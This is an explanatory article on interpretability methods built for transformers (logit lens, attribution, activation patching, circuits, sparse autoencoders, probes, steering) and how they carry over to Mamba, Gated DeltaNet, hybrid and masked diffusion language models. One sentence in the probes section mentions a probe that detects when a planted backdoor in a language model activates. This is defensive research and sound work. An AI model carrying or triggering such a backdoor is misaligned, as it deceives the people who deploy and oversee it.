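# Interpreting diffusion, state-space and hybrid language models with methods built for transformers

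## What do the standard tools assume, and how do these models differ?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its output. Researchers examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, and try to work out which parts of the network produce a given behaviour and how. Nearly all of this work on language models studies transformers that write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists applying its methods to other architectures as an open problem.

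Several kinds of language model depart from that design. State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, carry a fixed-size memory from token to token instead of using attention, the transformer's mechanism for passing information between positions in a text. Hybrid models mix state-space layers with attention layers. Diffusion language models start from a text full of blanks and fill it in over several passes, many tokens at a time. Whether an interpretability tool still works on one of these models depends on what the tool assumes, and those assumptions are easiest to see on the transformer.

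### The transformer and its residual stream

An autoregressive model predicts each token from all the tokens before it. It treats the probability of a whole text as a product,

P(t_1, …, t_n) = P(t_1) × P(t_2 | t_1) × … × P(t_n | t_1, …, t_(n−1)),

and learns the factors. To write, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, draws one token, appends it to the text and starts again.

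Inside the model, every token first becomes a vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A layer consists of an attention block, which is a set of attention heads running in parallel, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network. Neither block overwrites the vector at a position. Each adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all layers communicate through it. After L layers the vector at a position is

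h_L = h_0 + Σ_(l = 1…L) (a_l + m_l),

where h_0 is the embedding, a_l the output of the attention block in layer l and m_l the output of the MLP. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, while a single head often works with only 64 or 128, so different heads can write to separate parts of the stream without interfering.

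Attention heads move information from one position to another. For each position, a head compares a query vector with the key vectors of the available positions and turns the results into weights that sum to one. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of a head at position i as

Σ_(j ≤ i) a_(i,j) x_j W_OV,

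where a_(i,j) is the weight on position j, x_j is the residual stream there, and W_OV is a learned matrix that fixes what the head copies. The weights settle where the information comes from and the matrix settles what it is, and Elhage and colleagues stress that one can study the two separately. The sum stops at j = i. This restriction, the causal mask, hides later tokens from earlier positions. MLPs do not mix positions at all. They apply the same transformation to each vector on its own.

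Layer normalisation complicates this slightly, because it rescales the vector before each block and again before the output. Analysts usually hold the rescaling factor fixed for a given input, which makes the step linear and lets them fold it into the neighbouring weights.

### Reading tokens out of the stream

At the end of the pass, the transformer compares the final vector with one unembedding vector for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the two is the token's logit. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, performs this last step early. It takes the residual stream after some middle layer and decodes it as though it were the final one:

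logits_l = W_U · norm(h_l),

where W_U is the matrix of unembedding vectors. Repeating this at every layer gives a trajectory of provisional predictions. Barez and colleagues describe a twelve-layer model reading the sequence A B C A B, in which the correct continuation, C, might enter the top twenty candidates at layer 6 and reach first place only at the last layer.

The logit lens works to the extent that middle layers already use the output layer's format, and often they do not. The tuned lens corrects for this by learning a separate linear map and offset for each layer, while the more recent Jacobian lens maps activations to the output using the model's average derivative. All three show what an observer can recover from an activation, but decoding alone cannot show whether the model goes on to use that information.

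Direct logit attribution splits the final score by its source. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains the difference, the logit lens identifies where an answer becomes visible, and direct logit attribution identifies which components write it. The method follows from two facts already given: the final vector is a sum, and a dot product distributes over sums. If u_y is the unembedding vector of token y, then, with normalisation held fixed,

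logit(y) = u_y · h_L = u_y · h_0 + Σ_l (u_y · a_l + u_y · m_l),

and each attention term splits further into one term per head. Take a toy model whose residual stream has two dimensions. It has to choose between "Mary", with unembedding vector (1, 2), and "John", with unembedding vector (2, 0).

| Component | Vector it adds | Score for Mary | Score for John | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
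| Head A | (0, 2) | 4 | 0 | +4 |
| Head B | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| MLP | (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| Final stream | (2, 2) | 6 | 4 | +2 |

Mary's logit is 2 higher than John's. Head A makes most of the positive contribution to this difference, and head B makes a negative one. Researchers usually report the logit difference, shown in the last column, because it equals the difference between the two log probabilities, as *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) notes. A difference of 2 makes Mary about 7.4 times as likely as John. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses the same algebra to divide each head's contribution among the positions it draws on, which links part of the score to particular words in the prompt.

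Such a table counts only direct contributions, so a head that affects the answer only through a later head gets no credit, however much the answer depends on it. To find those heads, researchers have to interfere with the model.

### Swapping activations between runs

Activation patching replaces some activations in one run of a model with activations saved from a run on a different input. Its other names include causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). A basic experiment needs two prompts that differ in one respect, and three passes through the model. For example, *PatchLens* (2026) uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model continues with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it continues with "Rome".

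In the clean run, the researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves its activations. The corrupted run uses the Colosseum prompt and gives the baseline. In the patched run, the researcher uses the Colosseum prompt again but replaces the activation at one layer and one position with the one saved from the clean run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. If nothing changes, the relevant information was elsewhere. A full study repeats the swap across layers, positions and pairs of prompts to map where the information is at each stage.

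A common way to score a patch is the share of the gap that it closes. Suppose the logit difference between Paris and Rome is +4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and +2 in the patched run. The patch has then recovered six of eight points, or 75%. Researchers also run the experiment in reverse and put a corrupted activation into a clean run, which tests whether the behaviour needs that activation. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, the effect of a set of components S on input x is

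s_S(x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with S replaced)),

where f is the model and M is a measure such as the logit difference. Ablation is the cruder variant, in which the replacement is zero or an average activation.

Unlike the lenses, patching gives causal evidence, but a single patch gives only a limited amount. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) works out which interactions between components are missed when an experimenter changes one site at a time. In an idealised model with linear connections, the missed interactions account for 30.0% of the dimensions of a family of cubic functions when two sites interact, and 71.4% when five do. These figures do not directly measure how often such interactions are missed in real language models. Even so, a component can seem to do nothing if its effect appears only when another component also changes.

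### Circuits, induction heads and the indirect object task

A circuit is a small set of components, with the connections between them, that accounts for a given behaviour. Formally, the whole model is a graph whose nodes are heads and MLPs and whose edges are the routes between them, and a circuit is a part of that graph. Researchers test a single edge with path patching, which changes what one component sends to another and leaves its other outputs alone. Two automated methods build on path patching. ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) works back from the output, patches each edge in turn and discards those whose effect falls below a threshold. Edge attribution patching is faster because it estimates all the effects at once from gradients, using two forward passes and one backward pass, but this approximation can miss nonlinear effects.

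The best-known small circuit contains induction heads and continues repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, the model should predict C, because C followed B the last time. The circuit uses two heads in different layers. The earlier one, the previous-token head, copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C also holds information about B. When the model reaches the second B, the induction head attends to the position of C because it holds that information, and raises the score of C as the next token. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads could explain in-context learning (the use of earlier text to predict later text) in small attention-only transformers, and that they formed only in models with at least two attention layers. In larger models with MLPs the mechanism is more complicated, but it still matches an earlier passage and copies what came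 next.

Indirect object identification is a larger test case. The model reads an unfinished sentence such as "After Mary and John sat down to lunch, John passed the salt to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied this task in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the logit difference averaged 3.56.

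Wang and colleagues traced most of the behaviour to 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. Three of the classes match the steps of a procedure that a person could follow:

- Duplicate-token heads, active at the second "John", detect that the name has occurred before.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John".
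- Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Previous-token heads and induction heads provide a second way to detect the repeated name. Several kinds of evidence support the labels. Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated ones and patched the resulting activations into the direct path from each head to the output. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Three of these, the name movers, put the name they attended to among the top five tokens in more than 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

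The study also found complications that recur in later work. Some heads wrote against the correct answer, like head B in the toy table. Others, the backup name movers, took over the copying only after the researchers had knocked out the regular name movers. The circuit passed several checks of faithfulness (whether it performs the task as well as the full model), completeness and minimality, but failed the most demanding ones, and Wang and colleagues left the MLPs largely unexamined. Even so, the task has become a standard benchmark. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it in an experiment on GPT-2 small because the answer is a single token, the sentence templates vary in controlled ways and earlier studies provide a circuit for comparison. That circuit also makes the task a natural first test for a new architecture.

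### Features, probes and steering

Heads and neurons are convenient units because the architecture supplies them, but many respond to several unrelated things at once. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conclude from this that networks do not naturally divide along architectural lines. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look for finer units. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation h as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns h into a list of feature strengths z, almost all of them zero, and its decoder D rebuilds the activation from that list. In the classic form, training minimises

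‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises the use of many features, and λ sets the balance between the two. In a popular variant, the researcher instead fixes how many features may be active at once, commonly between 32 and 150. The dictionary is several times wider than the activation. For GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, an eightfold expansion gives 6,144 features. People or other language models then name each feature from the passages that activate it most strongly. The model may not use a feature even if its name is sensible, and the SAE may reconstruct an activation well without capturing the computation behind it.

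A probe tests for a single property that the researcher picks in advance, such as whether a sentence is true. The researcher collects activations from labelled examples and trains a small classifier to predict the label. A linear probe has the form ŷ = g(W h + b), where g turns a raw score into a prediction. Probes take little compute and can detect things that ordinary testing misses. Barez and colleagues cite one that predicted, almost without error, when a deliberately planted backdoor in a language model would become active. They also point out that a probe can succeed by using a correlated cue, or information that the rest of the model ignores. One remedy is to erase the direction that the probe found and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

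Steering turns a reading into an intervention. The researcher adds a vector v to the activations while the model runs,

h′ = h + c · v,

with c setting the strength. One common source for v is the difference between average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, for example prompts that a model refuses and prompts that it answers. SAE features and probe directions also serve. If the addition reliably shifts behaviour in the expected direction, it supports the claim that the direction has a causal role, though not that the model represents the concept in that direction alone. Steering vectors also tend to lose their effect on inputs unlike those that produced them.

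### Recurrence in place of attention

A state-space model (SSM) passes information along a text through a recurrence. At position t, each layer updates a fixed-size memory, the recurrent state s_t, and computes its output y_t from it:

s_t = A_t s_(t−1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t s_t

Here x_t is the layer's input at that position. A_t controls how much of the old state is kept, B_t controls how the new input is added to the state, and C_t controls how the output is computed from the state. Earlier SSMs used the same three matrices at every position. In Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, the matrices depend on the input, so a layer can keep information from one token and ignore another.

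Suppose the state is a single number and the inputs are 4, 7 and 2. With A = 0.5 and B = 1 throughout, the state goes from 4 to 9 to 6.5, and the first token contributes only 1 to the final value. Now suppose the second token is filler, and the layer has learned to set A = 1 and B = 0 for it. The state stays at 4. If A = 1 and B = 1 for the third token, the state ends at 6, and the first token still contributes its full 4.

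In Mamba, a single positive number for each channel, the step size Δ_t, enters both A_t and B_t, so it controls both how much of the old state is kept and how strongly the new input is written. The fraction of the old state that survives is exp(Δ_t A), which lies between 0 and 1 because A is negative. A larger step size therefore erases more of the old state and writes the new input more strongly. Each channel has its own small state, although the matrices that govern it depend on the whole input vector. The version with 2.8 billion parameters has 5,120 channels per layer with 16 numbers each, so each layer's state holds 81,920 numbers regardless of the text's length. A transformer's memory grows with the text because it stores keys and values for every earlier token.

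As in a transformer, each Mamba block reads from a residual stream and adds its result back, and an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into logits. But a single kind of block replaces the transformer's separate attention and MLP parts. It sends its input through a short convolution, which blends the current position with the three before it, then through the recurrence, and multiplies the result by a gate computed from the same input. Information can therefore pass between neighbouring tokens through the convolution as well as through the recurrent state.

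### Matrix memories and hybrids

Linear attention arrives at a similar recurrence from the transformer side. It keeps the queries, keys and values of ordinary attention and drops the softmax, which allows it to compress the past into one matrix. That matrix S_t works as a lookup table: the layer stores values under keys and retrieves them with a query, o_t = S_tᵀ q_t. The simplest version only ever adds to the table, and old entries blur together. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, set out the successive repairs, of which Gated DeltaNet combines two:

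S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_(t−1) + β_t k_t v_tᵀ.

Read from the inside out, the formula first removes a fraction β_t of whatever the table holds under the current key k_t, then scales the whole table by a factor α_t between 0 and 1, and finally writes the new value v_t under that key with strength β_t. When the key has length one, β_t = 1 replaces the old entry and β_t = 0 leaves it unchanged apart from this scaling. Suppose a door in a story is open and later shut. A plain additive memory would hold both values under the door's key, whereas this update can replace the first with the second, though learned keys are rarely this neat. The model computes a new α_t and β_t for each head at every token. Gated DeltaNet-2 has separate controls for erasing and writing in each channel.

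No such rule removes the basic constraint that a fixed-size state has to hold more associations as the text grows. Hatamizadeh and colleagues identify exact retrieval from long contexts as the hard case. Softmax attention handles it well because it keeps every earlier token available. Hybrid models therefore interleave many layers that carry a recurrent state with some that retain full attention. Jamba, an early large example with 52 billion parameters, combines Mamba and attention layers in this way. Both kinds of layer read from and write to the same residual stream.

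Mamba, Gated DeltaNet models and hybrids are normally autoregressive. Like GPT-2, they predict the next token from the earlier ones, append it and repeat. They differ from GPT-2 in how information about the earlier tokens reaches the current position. Diffusion models are the only designs compared here that don't generate text from left to right.

### Masked diffusion

Diffusion models first succeeded with images. They learn to remove noise added during training, then generate a picture by starting from pure noise. This method is hard to apply to text because text consists of discrete symbols, as ICLR Blogposts' *dLLM* explains, so most diffusion work on language has turned to discrete forms of noise. Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, replaces gradual Gaussian noise with random jumps between a finite number of states for the discrete case. Continuous versions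 for text also exist. *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026) dates the shift in momentum towards discrete methods to late 2023 and describes the reasons for it as speculative.

In masked diffusion the noise is a blank. For each training text, the procedure draws a number t between 0 and 1 and replaces every token, independently, with a mask symbol with probability t. The model sees the damaged text and outputs a probability distribution over the vocabulary for each blank. Training lowers

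−(1/t) Σ_(masked i) log p(x_i | damaged text),

averaged over texts, values of t and random choices of blanks, where x_i is the original token at position i. The factor 1/t makes up for the smaller number of blanks in lightly masked texts. Because t varies over the whole range, the model learns to restore a text with one missing word and also to produce one from almost nothing. LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that Nie and colleagues trained from scratch in 2025, is the example that the blog post *Diffusion Language Models* sets against the left-to-right tradition.

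Generation runs the process backwards. The model receives the prompt followed by a block of masks, called the canvas. Each denoising step is a full pass over the text that predicts a token for every mask. The sampling procedure keeps some of these predictions, often the most confident, and leaves the other positions masked. The next step starts from the partly filled text, and this repeats until no masks remain. If asked for a sentence about the capital of France, a model might place "Paris" and the final full stop in the first step and fill in the words between them later. In the basic scheme, tokens stay fixed once placed, while other schemes let the model mask them again or replace them.

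The number of steps is adjustable. Filling in many tokens per step is meant to make generation faster, but tokens added in the same step are drawn from separate distributions, which depend on the text before that step and not on the other tokens being added. Using more steps gives the model more chances to make its words fit together.

A masked diffusion model usually makes its predictions with a transformer, which has heads, MLPs and a residual stream but no causal mask. Any position can therefore use information from any other, including blanks and words further to the right. dIESL (2026), a working group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, classes masked diffusion as non-autoregressive, along with models that generate text by inserting or editing tokens.

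### Six assumptions

The standard tools grew up on autoregressive transformers, and they rely, separately or together, on the following assumptions about the model.

1. Attention carries all traffic between positions. MLPs, normalisation and the unembedding each work on one position at a time, so the attention heads cover every route by which one token can influence the processing of another.
2. The residual stream is the place to read. The lenses decode it, and probes, SAEs and steering vectors usually target it, on the understanding that it holds what the model has computed so far at that position.
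3. Output scores are a sum over one pass. Direct logit attribution adds up what each component wrote during a single run of the model, and the total is the token's logit.
4. Later positions cannot affect earlier ones. A patch at one position can change that position and those after it, and a circuit runs from left to right through the text.
5. One pass is the whole computation behind a token. A single run over the preceding text reproduces every activation that went into the scores for the next token.
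6. Heads and MLPs are the natural units. They are the usual nodes of a circuit, and labels such as "induction head" and "name mover" describe what one of them does.

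## Can a state-space layer be read as if it were attention?

A Mamba layer computes no attention weights, so researchers can't plot them to see which earlier words contributed to the output at a given position. But the layer's recurrence implies a set of weights, which Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) derived in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* by writing the recurrence out in full. Several later methods build on that derivation.

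### Unrolling the recurrence

Start from an empty state and apply s_t = A_t s_(t−1) + B_t x_t and y_t = C_t s_t to two tokens:

y_1 = C_1 B_1 x_1

y_2 = C_2 A_2 B_1 x_1 + C_2 B_2 x_2

Each further token multiplies everything already in the state by one more A and adds one new term. In general,

y_i = Σ_(j ≤ i) α_(i,j) x_j, where α_(i,j) = C_i (A_i A_(i−1) … A_(j+1)) B_j.

An attention head's output is also a weighted sum over the current and earlier positions. Ali and colleagues call the state-space layer's table of weights α its hidden attention. C_i acts as the query and B_j as the key. The product of the A's, which measures how much of token j remains after the tokens in between, has no counterpart in an ordinary attention head.

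Older state-space models also have a table of weights between tokens, but because their matrices are fixed, each weight depends only on how far apart the two tokens are. Ali and colleagues therefore group Mamba, but not the older models, with attention.

Take three tokens and a state that is a single number, with A_2 = 0.5, A_3 = 0.9 and every B and C equal to 1. The weights are:

| | on token 1 | on token 2 | on token 3 |
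|---|---|---|---|
| Output at token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output at token 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Output at token 3 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 1 |

The 0.45 is 0.9 × 0.5, because token 1 passes through two updates to reach token 3. If the inputs are 4, 7 and 2, the last row gives 1.8 + 6.3 + 2 = 10.1. Running the recurrence gives the same result, with the state going from 4 to 9 to 10.1.

### Where the analogy with softmax breaks

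The last row sums to 2.35, whereas softmax would make it sum to one. Unlike softmax weights, then, Mamba weights are not shares of a fixed total. They can also be negative, since B and C can have either sign. Ali and colleagues plot absolute values, rescaled for each matrix, so their plots don't show a weight's sign or true size.

A Mamba layer also has far more matrices than a transformer layer. A transformer layer has one per head, or 12 in GPT-2 small. A Mamba layer has one per channel, or 5,120 in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, and each of those is a sum of 16, one for every number in the channel's state. That is too many to inspect by eye, so researchers usually average over channels, which can hide two channels that do opposite things. Mamba-2 eases the problem by grouping the channels into a smaller number of heads, which leaves fewer matrices to examine. In *Transformers are SSMs*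 (2024), Tri Dao and Albert Gu restricted Mamba-2's A to a single number times the identity matrix and proved that the layer is then a form of masked linear attention. *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) writes the resulting weight as a decay multiplied by a query-key score.

Changing token 2 also changes the influence of token 1, because token 2 sets A_2, which is part of token 1's weight. This difference is less visible but matters more for interpretation. Suppose an experimenter replaces token 2 with a filler word that has an input of 0 and sets A_2 to 1. Token 2 contributed 6.3 in the table, so the output should drop from 10.1 to 3.8. It drops only to 5.6, because setting A_2 to 1 raises token 1's contribution from 1.8 to 3.6.

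Softmax attention also has interactions of this kind. If token 2 gets more weight, the weights of all other tokens shrink by the same factor, whereas A_2 scales down only the contributions of tokens before token 2 and does not affect token 3.

The linear reading is therefore exact only when the gates are frozen, with A, B and C held at their values from one run. It correctly accounts for what each token contributed in that run, but does not predict what the layer would do if a word in the text were changed.

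### First tests, on images

Ali and colleagues ran their main quantitative tests on Vision Mamba, a version of the architecture that treats image patches as tokens. They turned the hidden attention into heatmaps in three ways. Raw attention averages the matrices. Attention rollout also multiplies them across layers, after adding the identity matrix to represent the residual stream. Mamba-Attribution weights the matrices by gradients for a chosen class to highlight what mattered for that class.

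To test whether the heatmaps were faithful, they blacked out between 10% and 90% of the image and measured the area under the classifier's accuracy curve. If a heatmap is right, accuracy should fall quickly when the most relevant pixels are blacked out first and slowly when the least relevant are. They also measured how well each heatmap overlapped with the object's outline. The table gives Vision Mamba's score first, then the score of a vision transformer of similar size.

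| Heatmap | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Overlap with object (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 17.3 / 20.7 | 34.0 / 40.8 | 45.1 / 36.9 |
| Rollout | 18.8 / 20.6 | 41.9 / 43.5 | 51.5 / 47.9 |
| Attribution | 16.6 / 15.4 | 39.6 / 48.1 | 54.2 / 60.6 |

Mamba tends to score lower than the transformer whichever pixels are blacked out first. Ali and colleagues suspect this is because Mamba is more sensitive to black patches, and they warn against using these scores to rank the two architectures. For text, their attention maps from a small Mamba and a transformer of similar size both show links between distant words in the deeper layers.

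### The convolution and the output gate

Hidden attention covers the recurrence but leaves out the short convolution before it, the SiLU activation function between the two, and the output gate after it. SiLU multiplies a number by its own sigmoid.

The convolution can do a job that a whole attention head does in a transformer. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) examined models trained on text that lists keys with their values and later repeats a key, whose value the model has to supply. In the trained models, the convolution left the values in place and shifted the keys along by one position. Each value then shared a position with the key that preceded it, so the recurrence could match the repeated key and return the value. In a transformer's induction circuit, the previous-token head does this shifting. A map of the recurrence alone shows that the model draws on the value's position,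 but not how the key got there.

Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, added the missing parts by writing each as a matrix, again frozen at its values in one run. The whole block becomes

H = W α Z M,

where M is the convolution, Z the scaling that SiLU applies, α the hidden attention and W the output gate. On the object-overlap test, attribution with the full matrix scored 62.5, against 53.2 with the recurrence alone. Leaving out only the gate gave 55.8, and leaving out only the convolution gave 50.6, which is worse than using the recurrence by itself. SiLU hardly mattered. For language models the gain over the earlier formula was about 2% on one perturbation test and at least 10% on another.

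*LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) goes further by computing the vector that each token contributed, as in direct logit attribution. SiLU makes this difficult because it acts on a blend of four tokens and does not distribute over sums. If two tokens each supply 1 to the blend, SiLU returns 1.76 for the total, but applying it to each separately gives 0.73 + 0.73 = 1.46. Pitorro and Treviso apply SiLU to each token's share separately anyway, which was more accurate than the Taylor expansions they tried. The output gate and the extra normalisation in Mamba-2 are easier to handle, and they treat both as fixed multipliers at the receiving position. They also built an exact version by removing SiLU and training the model further. This reduced the decomposition error to zero and barely changed translation quality (83.3 against 83.4 on a standard metric).

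LaTIM and hidden attention were compared on two tasks with known answers. In one, models with 13 million parameters learned to repeat a string of 50 tokens, so each copied token should draw on its original or a close neighbour. On Mamba-2, LaTIM ranked the expected links above the others with an area under the curve of 0.98, compared with 0.79 for hidden attention. On Mamba-1 the gap was small, 0.88 against 0.84. The other task was translation from German, where people had marked which words correspond. At each method's best layer, the error rate on a 130-million-parameter Mamba-1 was 0.46 for LaTIM and 0.84 for hidden attention. Both tests check a map against the links a person would expect, so a faithful map would look wrong if the model solved the task in another way.

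*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, which propagates the output score back through the network one layer at a time, with the aim of keeping the total constant. The paper identifies three places in Mamba where the simplest version, multiplying each input by its gradient, fails to preserve the total.

If the recurrence yields 3 and the output gate is 2, their product is 6, but the simple rule credits 6 to each factor, for a total of 12. MambaLRP halves the credit, so each factor gets 3 and the total matches the product. It holds the sigmoid constant in SiLU, and A, B and C constant in the recurrence. Holding A, B and C constant is the same as the frozen-gate reading, so MambaLRP assigns 1.8, 6.3 and 2 in the three-token example.

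Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the relevance scores by removing input tokens from most to least relevant, then in the reverse order, and comparing the damage. On film reviews with Mamba-130M, MambaLRP scored 1.978 and Mamba-Attribution 1.190, while random relevance scores came out near zero. On images, MambaLRP scored 4.715 and Mamba-Attribution 2.676. Without the constant-gate rule for the recurrence, MambaLRP's results fell to 0.577 on reviews and 0.144 on images. Dropping any other rule had a much smaller effect.

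That result is surprising because the rule discards a real effect, one token's influence on how much of another the model retains. The likely explanation is that including the gate gradients may add more noise than information, since a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in a gate, while deleting a word changes the gate a great deal.

The ranking of the two methods also depends on the test. In Pitorro and Treviso's copying experiment, MambaLRP had an area under the curve of 0.40, below the 0.5 expected from chance. In translation, it beat the variant of LaTIM that combines all layers, with an error rate of 0.50 against 0.68. MambaLRP traces the final output to the input words, while LaTIM does best at showing which tokens mix within a single layer, and a method that does one of these well may not do the other well.

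### Cutting the connections

Attention knockout intervenes in the model's computation, whereas the methods above all estimate influence from a run that has already happened. In a transformer, the experimenter sets the attention weight between two positions to zero over several layers and checks whether the model still gives the right answer. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, applied this technique to state-space models. In Mamba-1, they set the chosen entry of the hidden attention matrix to zero. Mamba-2's fast algorithm never builds the matrix, so they rewrote the layer to compute it explicitly.

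The unrolled form makes such a precise cut possible. In the running recurrence, the state has already merged all earlier tokens by the time it reaches the last position, so it has no separate entry to delete. In their 2024 work on Mamba, which is mainly about locating and editing facts, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau had blocked a token from every later position at once.

Endy and colleagues used 672 factual prompts, such as "Beats Music is owned by", that all the models in their main comparison completed correctly. They blocked the route to the last token from one of four sources: the subject ("Beats Music"), the relation ("is owned by"), the first token of the prompt, or the last token itself. They did this in nine consecutive layers at a time, slid this window through the network, and recorded the relative change in the probability of the right answer. They report the results as curves over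 depth and give no single faithfulness score.

Blocking the subject in the later middle layers made the right answer much less likely in Mamba-1, Mamba-2, GPT-2 and two more recent transformer families, Llama 3 and Mistral. In the Mamba models, the sensitive layers were at roughly 70% of the depth. All these models seem to gather information at the subject first and move it to the end of the prompt later.

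The other sources separated the architectures:

| Blocked source | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | Matters in later layers | Matters in later layers | Matters most in very early layers |
| Last token itself | Late cut first lowers, then sharply raises the right answer's probability | Little reliance | Little reliance |
| First token | Little effect | Little effect | Strong effect |

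Softmax is a plausible cause of the first-token effect. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head must assign weight somewhere even when no position holds useful information, and in transformers that weight often goes to the first position. Mamba's weights don't have this constraint, so they can all be close to zero.

The last-token result is harder to explain. When Endy and colleagues cut the last token's connection to itself in the final nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before. By cutting the connection in one layer at a time, they traced the jump to the last layer. Falcon-Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter model of the Mamba-1 type, behaved similarly, while Mamba-2 showed a dip followed by a rise. They do not settle on a cause. The jump may reflect how the final layers behave when an intervention takes them outside their normal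 range, more than where the fact travels.

The main pattern appeared in Mamba-1 models from 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters and in Mamba-2 models from 130 million to 2.7 billion, and it persisted when the set of prompts changed. Wider windows of layers gave stronger but less precisely located effects. In the smallest models, nine layers make up 37.5% of the network, so narrower windows locate the effect better.

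Endy and colleagues also sorted the channels by how slowly their state decays and knocked out only some of them. Cutting the subject's connections in the slowest third had almost the same effect as cutting them in every channel, while cutting them in the fastest third had almost no effect. This is partly a matter of arithmetic, because a channel whose state decays within a token or two puts almost no weight on a subject several words back, so setting that weight to zero removes very little. The experiment still shows that the slow channels carry enough of the subject's information to account for most of the effect.

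The cuts are also less complete than in a transformer. Before the recurrence acts, the convolution copies part of each token into the next three positions, and cutting the subject's own positions leaves those copies in place. The gates at other positions also keep the values they computed from the uncut text. Endy and colleagues note that knockout does not reveal the role of the gates and the convolution, or what information passes along a connection. A drop in probability is good evidence that a route matters, but information may still have moved even if the probability doesn't change.

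### Gated DeltaNet

Linear attention also unrolls. In its plainest form the weight of token j on token t is the dot product k_jᵀ q_t, as *Dual DeltaNet* (2026) sets out. For the Gated DeltaNet update given earlier, the same unrolling yields

β_j k_jᵀ M_(j+1) … M_t q_t, where M_n = α_n (I − β_n k_n k_nᵀ).

Mamba's A lets each number in the state fade at its own rate. M_n also removes whatever the memory holds under the current key. The weight of token j drops to zero if a later token writes to exactly the same key at full strength, but is only multiplied by the overall factor α_n if the later key is perpendicular. A token's influence therefore depends on whether a later token writes to its key, and a reading with everything frozen cannot show which later token was responsible.

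*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the model's response fixed and scores it twice, once with the original prompt and once with the selected words replaced by an end-of-sequence token. It then divides the difference in log-probability among those words by passing it back through every operation in the network. Where ordinary backpropagation would use the slope at a single point, DeltaTrace uses the slope between the two runs, so the shares add up to the measured difference. When two quantities that multiply each other both change, it splits their joint effect equally.

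This changes the attribution in the three-token example. Suppose that masking tokens 1 and 2 sets both their inputs to 0 and A_2 to 1. The output falls from 10.1 to 2, leaving a difference of 8.1 to divide between them. The frozen reading gives 1.8 to token 1 and 6.3 to token 2. DeltaTrace's product rule uses the average of A_2 over the two runs, 0.75, and the average of the state before it, 2. Token 1 receives 0.9 × 0.75 × 4 = 2.7. Token 2 receives 6.3 for its own input, minus 0.9 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.9 for halving what was left of token 1, for a total of 5.4. The two scores still add up to 8.1, but token 2's score now includes the effect of its erasure. In a real Gated DeltaNet layer, the keys, values, queries and both gates all change together, and Liang and colleagues average the results of making the changes in two different orders.

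DeltaTrace was tested on Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid of attention and Gated DeltaNet layers, using 1,243 examples from 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks. On this model, it was compared only with FlashTrace, an earlier attribution method. One test masks the highest-ranked words step by step and measures how fast the response loses probability. DeltaTrace did better on 9 of the 13 tasks. On a stricter version, which also checks whether the size of the scores matches the size of the loss, it did better on 12. On HotpotQA, where answers depend on several facts, its top-ranked sentences included all the supporting facts in 95.83% of cases, against 58.33% for FlashTrace, though there were only 48 examples.

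The deletion tests probably favour DeltaTrace, because they replace words with the same end-of-sequence token that it uses for its comparison run. The supporting-facts test does not depend on that choice. Neither result isolates how well DeltaTrace traces information through the recurrent memory, because Qwen3.5-9B also contains ordinary attention layers. How much those layers contribute to retrieval is a separate question.

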